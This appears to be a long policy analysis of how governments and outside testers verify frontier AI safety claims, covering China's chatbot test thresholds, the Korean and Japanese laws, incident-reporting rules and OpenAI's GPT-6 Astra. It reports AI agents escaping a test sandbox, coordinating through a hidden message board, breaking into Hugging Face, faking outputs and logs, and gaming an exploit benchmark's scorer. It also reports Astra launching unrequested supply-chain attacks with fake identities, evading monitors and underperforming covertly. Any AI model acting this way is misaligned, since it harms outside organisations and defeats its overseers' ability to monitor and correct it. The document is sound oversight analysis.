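The numbers come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document known as TC260-003 that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. The 2024 document sets these tests:

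| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
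| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing the previous one with a chatbot that refuses to answer anything. To test the answers, the assessor takes three samples of at least 1,000 answers each. Human reviewers check one sample, keyword searches are used on another, and classification software is used on the third. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass.

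A chatbot can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass. If the 1,000 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, the 95% interval for the true failure rate of a chatbot with exactly 100 bad answers runs from about 8% to 12%. A chatbot with a true rate of 10% would then pass slightly more than half the time, and one with a rate of 12% would pass about 3% of the time. So a pass is decent evidence that the failure rate on such questions is below about 12%, but it provides almost no information about failures that happen once in 10,000 answers.

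The refusal test allows 15 failures in 300 questions. For a model with exactly 15 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 3% to 8%. If each rephrasing of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user would have a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but users learn from the ones that fail.

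The averages also hide failures on single risks. An appendix lists 31 risks, and the bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 on one risk, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and a chatbot that fails all ten will lose one percentage point.

This would matter most for severe misuse. If a cautious company added 20 questions about biological weapons to its bank of 500 questions the chatbot should refuse, about 12 would appear in the sample of 300. The chatbot could answer all 12 and still pass, as long as it wrongly answered no more than three of the others. A separate pass mark for weapons questions would prevent this, but the test has none.

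The company also writes the questions and, in the first round, marks the answers. Officials check this with questions of their own, but the CAC publishes the names of the services it accepts without their scores, so readers of the list can't tell a chatbot that scored 90% from one that scored 99.9%.

### How much of this is about catastrophic risk

Very little of it is. The 31 risks fall into five groups:

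- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, promoting terrorism or spreading false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven harms to other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- two ways of being too inaccurate or unreliable for a particular kind of service

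None of the 31 is specifically about helping someone make a weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping human control. Some dangerous answers would count as promoting terrorism or violence, but a dry, accurate laboratory protocol might not. The general provisions of the 2024 document do direct providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or biological and chemical weapons. The document doesn't include a question bank or pass mark for these risks.

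The test also measures the chatbot with its filters on, so a company can raise the score by blocking a list of words without changing the model. Testing with filters on is reasonable if officials want to know what the public will see, but the results are poor evidence about the many open-weight models that Chinese developers release, because users can remove the filters.

Two newer documents deal with these risks more directly. In September 2025, the same standards committee and other bodies released the second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covers misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and on what scale. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier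 AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It resembles Western companies' safety frameworks, setting "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a developer should not cross in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

Neither document is binding, but together they give Chinese companies and officials a shared description of what to test for. A later standard could make parts of it mandatory. Until then, a completed filing is evidence about content, and a verifier concerned with weapons or autonomy has to look for separate tests.

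### South Korea's threshold and its grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, its most relevant provision for frontier models, applies to AI systems above a training-compute threshold. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure that US state laws use. Under the decree, whether Article 32's duties apply also depends on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be.

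The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must have a representative in South Korea who handles this submission.

If Opus 5.5 is covered, the ministry should receive Anthropic's account of how it assessed and reduced the model's risks, presumably including weapons risks. But Anthropic would have written the account and chosen the tests, and the Act doesn't require an outside evaluator. It doesn't require a public version either, so the public gets no document comparable to California's transparency reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine US, European and voluntary frameworks and found that they share four measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework,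 risk assessment and risk mitigation. South Korea's safety duties clearly include the last two.

If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand material beyond the submission, send officials to a company's offices to examine its records, and order the company to stop or correct the breach. These inspection powers are stronger than those SB 53 gave California's attorney general, but the ministry can't use them just because a company that followed the rules has built a dangerous model.

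The maximum administrative fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The Act allows fines only for not telling users about AI where the law requires it, not appointing a domestic representative, or disobeying a corrective order, so a poor risk assessment alone doesn't lead to one. A corrective order would probably matter more to a developer than the fine for disobeying it.

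The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, and said that in the meantime it would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. As of December 2026, companies have had legal duties for most of a year with no realistic risk of a fine. The delay gives them time to learn the new law, but it also means that the absence of penalties so far is not evidence that they are complying.

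### What Japan can ask for

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The Act mainly promotes the development and use of AI in Japan. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to prepare a national AI plan and guidelines that fit international norms.

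Under the Act, the government gathers information about AI and analyses cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information. Businesses that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. The headquarters can also ask outside parties for documents or explanations when it particularly needs them.

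None of this carries a penalty. If officials asked Anthropic for the red-team transcripts behind the CB-2 finding and it refused, they couldn't fine the company, enter its offices or take Opus 5.5 off the market under this Act. They could criticise it publicly or bring in a stricter law, and a company that wants government contracts might not want to antagonise them. Older laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply and carry their own sanctions, but they don't require anyone to prove that a frontier model is safe.

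Japan also set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute has published guides on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming. Companies can use these guides to design their tests, but the institute has no statutory right to run the tests itself.

The case for this approach is that companies may share more when they don't fear punishment, and that Japan can respond quickly to new risks by changing guidelines. The argument about sharing is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect in Japan, but much weaker for a developer with an unfavourable result, whose documents a verifier most needs.

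### What each government ends up knowing

| | UK | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, if the developer agrees | Assessment, chatbot, and explanations of data and algorithms | Risk assessment results; records and offices after a suspected breach | What companies agree to provide |
| Who does the tests | AISI | The company or its assessor, then officials | The developer | The developer |
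| What the public sees | Selected results | Names of accepted services | No required safety report | Guidelines and whatever companies choose to publish |
| Power to stop a release | None | Can refuse a filing or suspend a service | Can order a company to end a breach | None under the 2025 Act |

Of the four, AISI's tests provide the most useful evidence about dangerous capabilities, because its own staff choose the tasks and mark the answers. But AISI is not fully independent, because, like METR, it needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model. The events of September showed that it may need the US government's goodwill too.

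Chinese officials don't depend on a company's goodwill and can keep its product from the public. They have mostly used this power to control what chatbots say. If the CAC added separately scored tests for weapons and cyberattacks to the filing, it could refuse a model that failed them without new legislation. In the UK, testers could find such a danger, but no official could act on it.

South Korea could make better use of its existing law if the ministry asked developers to let the country's AI Safety Institute rerun a few of the tests they file. A developer could decline, but the ministry would at least learn which results the company was unwilling to have repeated.

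## Incident reports as a check on earlier claims

An incident can reveal a failure that no tester thought to look for, because nobody chose its conditions in the way a developer does when testing its own model. If a company says its models can't leave a test environment, one escape proves it wrong. A claim about a rate is harder to refute. If the company says its isolation fails less than once in 10,000 runs, one escape in 50,000 runs is compatible with the claim, while one in 50 is strong evidence against it. Readers can't check the claimed rate against a report that describes an escape but leaves out the number of runs.

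A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Officials hear about an incident only if someone detects it, the legal definition covers it and the company reports it. If each of these happened half the time, independently of the others, officials would learn of one incident in eight, and about half of the years with five incidents would produce no reports.

### What the laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

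- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

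The first three require actual harm, so under these laws a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody was hurt, however capable the model was.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines for the companies that signed it.

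| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident above | The same | The same | A serious cybersecurity breach, or one of the harms in the AI Act |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
| Start of the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
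| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Position in July 2026 | In force | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | Applied to signatories, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August |

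California's 15-day reporting period runs from the discovery of an incident, according to the enacted text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, although a California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as running from the incident itself. The period therefore never begins for a developer that doesn't discover the incident. New York's wording is better on this point because a company that already has the facts can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

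California and New York require an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Signatories to the EU Code must also analyse the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The root-cause analysis could show which safeguard failed, which a minimal state report might leave out.

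The public won't see the state reports, since both California and New York exempt them from public records requests. California's first anonymised annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. The public, including victims, can also file reports in both states. The state offices receiving the reports must review those from developers but may decide whether to review those from the public.

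The other governments have no incident-reporting rules as specific to frontier models. South Korea's largest developers must monitor and respond to safety incidents. Chinese providers must report illegal content to the authorities, which mainly checks chatbot output. The UK and Japan have no reporting duty specifically for frontier developers.

### From the first warning to the disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although the company had not enabled communication between them. In late May, an internal team noticed this kind of messaging, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation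 could continue. An outage led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July. Its repairs happened to erase the agents' improvised message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed or how much the agents were coordinating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face to get help with ExploitGym, an OpenAI test that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

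Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find out that its own agents were responsible.

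### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California's SB 53 was the only state law in force. It can cover a model that a company uses only internally, so OpenAI wasn't exempt just because the main model was unreleased. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only kind of incident that could apply is the fourth, deception, which has three elements.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In August, Greenblatt reported that agents had deliberately produced false outputs in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the dataset, and had tried to alter logs. He also found that these false outputs looked like easily noticed trials and that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive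 humans. But the law doesn't mention motive, so faking the records a developer uses to check a run probably satisfies this element.

The second element concerns the setting. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so this element is arguably satisfied too. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly than its text, saying it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

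The incident must also have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Agents that steal private code while looking for help with a test don't clearly demonstrate a higher risk of harm on that scale, and Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy.

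OpenAI therefore probably didn't have to report the attack in California, although a cautious company would have filed anyway. State officials reached the same conclusion. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their evidence of tampering 16 days later.

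If the attack had counted as a reportable incident, California's reporting period would have run from 20 July to 4 August, ending more than three weeks before that evidence became public. A company can't tell whether the law requires a report until it knows whether its model deceived it and whether the risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this information. A company in doubt can still file early, since California and New York both allow amended reports.

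If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, their deadline would have been 23 July. The shorter deadline would have made little difference, because those laws use the same definition. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require reports of more kinds of events without waiting for the legislature.

The attack was probably reportable under the EU Code, however. OpenAI had signed the Code, and control over another company's production servers is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. The five-day reporting period would have run from 20 to 25 July. OpenAI told Commission officials before it went public on 21 July, which was early enough, though an informal notice may not have contained everything the Code requires. OpenAI could invoke the AI Act's exclusion for testing before release, since an unreleased model carried out most of the attack and GPT-5.6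 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, by Greenblatt's estimate. But the Code also covers development.

### Access to Australia's Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

This access probably wasn't reportable in California either, unless it caused injuries or involved deception that demonstrated a catastrophic risk. If it was reportable, a report on 10 September would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. Under New York's and Illinois's future rules, OpenAI would have had to report the access by 3 September even if it discovered it as late as 31 August. If the access was a serious breach under the EU Code, the latest possible deadline would have been 5 September.

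These duties are all owed to authorities in the United States and Europe, so telling the Australian government wouldn't have satisfied any of them. None of the four instruments requires a developer to tell the victim, who usually has the most urgent need to know.

### How other breaches came to light

In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean that their models had never broken out. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed breaches by models under test, and Anthropic's involved three outside organisations. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A count of official reports would therefore have missed them.

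Outsiders found some of the other incidents. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its May risk report.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face is limited evidence of how willing companies are to report incidents. OpenAI reported promptly once it had made the connection, but the victim had already gone public and contacted the police. A better measure is how quickly a company reports an incident that nobody else has noticed, but outsiders rarely learn enough to calculate it.

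### Would a wider definition help?

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, showed advanced capability in an area such as biology or hacking, or involved the failure of a safety measure. The Hugging Face attack would qualify on all three grounds. They would also let agencies demand details and investigate.

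A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A very wide reporting duty could bring officials hundreds of minor reports. It would also give companies a reason to look less carefully, because they would have to report whatever they found. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining less urgent events in periodic reports, which would reduce the number of separate reports. To keep companies from looking less carefully, the law would also have to require them to look for incidents.

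OpenAI wants SB 53 to require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover the messaging in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

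State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill required developers to report critical failures of technical controls within 72 hours, but only if the failures demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. OpenAI could have disputed that this incident did so, just as it could dispute SB 53's third element.

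### What employees can tell officials

Someone at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, eight weeks before the company's leaders understood them. Whistleblower rules determine whether such a person can safely report them to the authorities.

SB 53 protects safety staff, whom it calls "covered employees", when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports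 through it, and inform directors at least quarterly.

The threshold for danger is based on the same definition of catastrophe as the duty to report incidents. An OpenAI engineer who was worried about agents' messages in May might not have qualified for protection under that threshold, because unauthorised messages fall far short of 50 casualties. The engineer would have had a stronger claim if the company had promised in its safety framework to stop such behaviour, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. Disclosures to journalists also aren't on the protected list.

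Illinois will protect covered employees who report violations or substantial risks to public safety, and will require anonymous internal reporting channels, according to the National Law Review. The amended New York Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and a company that punishes someone after a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. But the directive works through member states' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

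### What outside investigators can add

Companies choose what to put in their own accounts of incidents, but METR and Redwood Research were able to check part of OpenAI's. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment. They say the report notes any redactions by OpenAI that mattered to their conclusions.

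Their most useful finding for a verifier may be that agents most often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's account describes agents looking for answers and mistakenly worrying that the scorer would reject them for cheating. The two accounts are broadly consistent. An incident report with only a date and a short description would not have included either explanation.

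The investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how well the company investigated and repaired it. Almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July, so they can't explain why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

Officials with legal powers can go further by demanding internal records. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic could produce similar records. Emails from May and June would show who knew about the message board and who decided to continue. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely. Logs written at the time would be better evidence than memories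 collected months later. METR also wants companies to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### Which earlier claims the incidents weaken

The attack contradicted OpenAI's claims about isolation. The company says it had tested and validated the environment, but agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses. Its testers may have done competent work and still been wrong, because testing an environment against known attacks does little to show whether it can withstand unknown ones.

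It also weakens METR's conclusion in June that OpenAI would probably notice worse misbehaviour because it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. OpenAI now says it did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the evaluations involved in the attack. METR's inference was reasonable for activity that OpenAI was monitoring, but didn't apply to these evaluations.

Scores from the affected runs could also overstate how well the models did the set tasks, because within four hours agents had a general way of cheating on ExploitGym, and OpenAI's scorer did not check whether an agent had solved a task as intended. The attack still showed that the models could hack a real company. The agents influenced one another through the board, so the 700 out of 1,200 are statistically closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones, and the figure should not be read as a failure rate of 58%.

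OpenAI's main reply is that the models were running with fewer safeguards than its products have. In a test after the incident, it found that ChatGPT's production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is a good reason not to treat the attack as a test of ChatGPT. But the figure is the company's own measurement, and the remaining risk also depends on how often a model compromises infrastructure without these protections. If it did so in 10% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave it doing so in one run in 1,000.

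OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it had already used lessons from the incident to improve those monitors when it made this claim, so they may do less well against behaviour the company has not seen.

Anthropic attributes its breaches to misconfigured evaluations. If a test environment had internet access by mistake, a model that reached the internet did not have to break any isolation, so the incident is weak evidence that it could escape from a sound environment. It is much stronger evidence about the conduct of Anthropic, which is responsible for the configuration. The models' behaviour is still relevant, because they broke into real organisations once they could, although they may have thought these were part of the exercise. The breaches do not bear directly on the CB-2 finding for Claude Opus 5.5,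 which concerns weapons expertise, but they are a reason for a verifier to check the configuration records behind that finding instead of assuming that Anthropic ran every test as described.

OpenAI has since made a more specific promise. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check this by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause.

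## One cybersecurity claim followed through each instrument

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI justified the release in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, where it said it believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI admits that Astra has a dangerous capability, whereas Anthropic, in its CB-2 finding, denies that Claude Opus 5.5 has one. Anyone checking the Astra claim should therefore spend most of their time on the safeguards.

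### What the claim covers

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also gives this rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to minimise the risks of such a model sufficiently during development as well as before release. A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are necessary.

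The claim covers both a criminal using Astra to attack a well-protected system and Astra breaking into something nobody asked it to attack. State laws may only partly cover the first case, because they count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. They probably cover a criminal who gives Astra a goal and leaves it to work, but perhaps not one who directs each step.

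OpenAI also released Astra in more than one configuration. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, but 92% in Daybreak Blue, the configuration for vetted defenders. Evidence that ordinary users can't get exploits from Astra doesn't show that OpenAI vets defenders well, or that nobody can steal a vetted account.

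### What OpenAI tested and what outsiders checked

The table summarises the main evidence in the card, including results from Apollo Research, AISI and the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan.

| Part of the claim | OpenAI's evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | New exploits for a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges solved, none on fully hardened targets |
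| Resistance to misuse | 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) | Four red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria; Gray Swan hijacked Astra with hidden instructions in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts |
| Staying within authorised limits | No attacks on planted targets (Sol: 55.4%); 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (Sol: 73) | AISI: unrequested attacks in simulation; Apollo: false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
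| Detection of misbehaviour | Monitoring of internal use and most public use | AISI: Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitors, but AISI didn't test whether it does |

OpenAI and Irregular got different results when they tested Astra's capability. In OpenAI's browser trial, experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the commercial version's security measures, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for Sol, and 30% on medium ones, up from 15%. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, so the set-up or the choice of targets may explain the difference. If Irregular's result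 is the better guide, OpenAI has been more cautious than its threshold required.

The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests in OpenAI's products, so the complete system should do better. But the comparison with Sol favors Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models. The four red-teaming companies, which OpenAI doesn't name, reported their results using OpenAI's criteria. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which a real attacker can't. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them.

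A monitor backs up these safeguards by reading Astra's reasoning and actions, and it can stop a task. It runs alongside the agent, so damage can occur before it reacts, and it can't automatically pause certain requests that reach Astra through OpenAI's programming interface. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage replicas of company systems and hide what it was doing, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages security staff. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read only its written reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Covert underperformance is less of a problem for the Astra claim than it would be for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because OpenAI has already given Astra its highest cyber rating.

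Apollo had only three days to test Astra. At the two highest reasoning settings Apollo reported, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% and 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded a similar warning about its own clean results.

### The test with the classifiers off

In AISI's simulation, an agent works on a hard hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and finds what looks like accidental internet access. Other language models simulate the network and tools, so no real systems are at risk. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody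 had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the challenge. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

AISI published this result on 28 September. OpenAI's card, dated 3 September, gives a lower figure for what appears to be the same evaluation. It reports 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. Neither account explains why 12% and 29.2% differ, so anyone citing either figure should give its source and conditions.

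OpenAI had found Sol far more likely than Astra to attack a planted target, but AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. But AISI also saw more attack activity overall from Astra, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI used two planted services in one benchmark, and acknowledges that this gives limited evidence about other tasks. Its description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" therefore depends on which tests OpenAI counts.

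These figures don't measure how often the released version attacks outsiders. AISI tested the model before release with its cyber classifiers off, which OpenAI built to block this kind of activity. AISI also chose a scenario that few customers will reproduce. To apply the 29.2% to the released version, a verifier would need to know what share of such attacks the production safeguards stop, and neither AISI's figures nor OpenAI's card includes that share. If the safeguards stopped 90%, about one run in 34 would still succeed in the same scenario. If they stopped 99%, about one in 340 would.

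Astra may also behave differently on a real network. It often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. An earlier AISI evaluation offers some evidence from outside simulation, since it gave agents live internet access. AISI found that agents acted outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs. It attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to one of the 35 runs of Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI notes that AISI had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers for that test too. These results don't show how often Astra would act outside a test's scope on a real network.

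The simulation more closely resembles work inside OpenAI, where staff run hacking tests with fewer safeguards than customers get. One such test led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it now monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, including training and evaluations.

### Six questions for nine instruments

The table shows how each instrument applies to the claim as of December 2026. The last column separates what officials or OpenAI have done, what someone could still require, and what the public doesn't know.

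| Instrument | Who must prove what, and to whom | With what access | When | How publicly | With what consequence | Astra so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI shows the AI Office that it has assessed and reduced systemic risk | Documents, and the model itself on demand | By release, with later updates | Mostly confidential | Orders, recall, fines of up to 3% of turnover | Done: questions about incidents and about monitoring new models. Possible: a compulsory test. Unknown: the content of the Model Report |
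| California SB 53 | OpenAI shows the public that it assessed catastrophic risk under its own framework | Published documents; records through an investigation or lawsuit | By release | Report public, internal-use summaries confidential | Up to $1 million per violation | Done: system card published on release day. Possible: a demand for records. Unknown: whether officials have compared the card with the framework |
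| New York, from 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus any reports the new office requires | By release | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Done: nothing, as the law wasn't in force. Possible: a report on a successor. Unknown: how much detail the office will want |
| Illinois, from 2028 | OpenAI shows an auditor it hires that it followed its framework | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Every year | Redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Done: nothing. Possible: an audit covering later models. Unknown: whether auditors will get to test them |
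| Order 14409 | No duty; officials judge cyber capability if OpenAI asks | The model, by agreement | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Secret | None in the order | Done: OpenAI submitted Astra. Possible: nothing without consent. Unknown: the result, and whether the NSA designated the model |
| White House Accord | OpenAI promises that an outside auditor will check its controls and report to a board committee | Whatever OpenAI grants | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No duty to publish | None in law | Done: OpenAI signed four assessors in November. Possible: nothing compulsory. Unknown: the standard they will apply |
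| A bank's supervisor | A bank shows examiners that it controls its own use of Astra | The bank's records and staff, perhaps some supplier services | During examinations | Confidential | Action against the bank | Done: general questions about AI agents. Possible: a demonstration that the bank can shut Astra down. Unknown: which banks use it |
| UK testing | No duty; AISI tests what OpenAI provides | The model, by agreement | Before release and later | Selected results | None | Done: tests with cyber safeguards off. Possible: nothing without consent. Unknown: results with all safeguards on |
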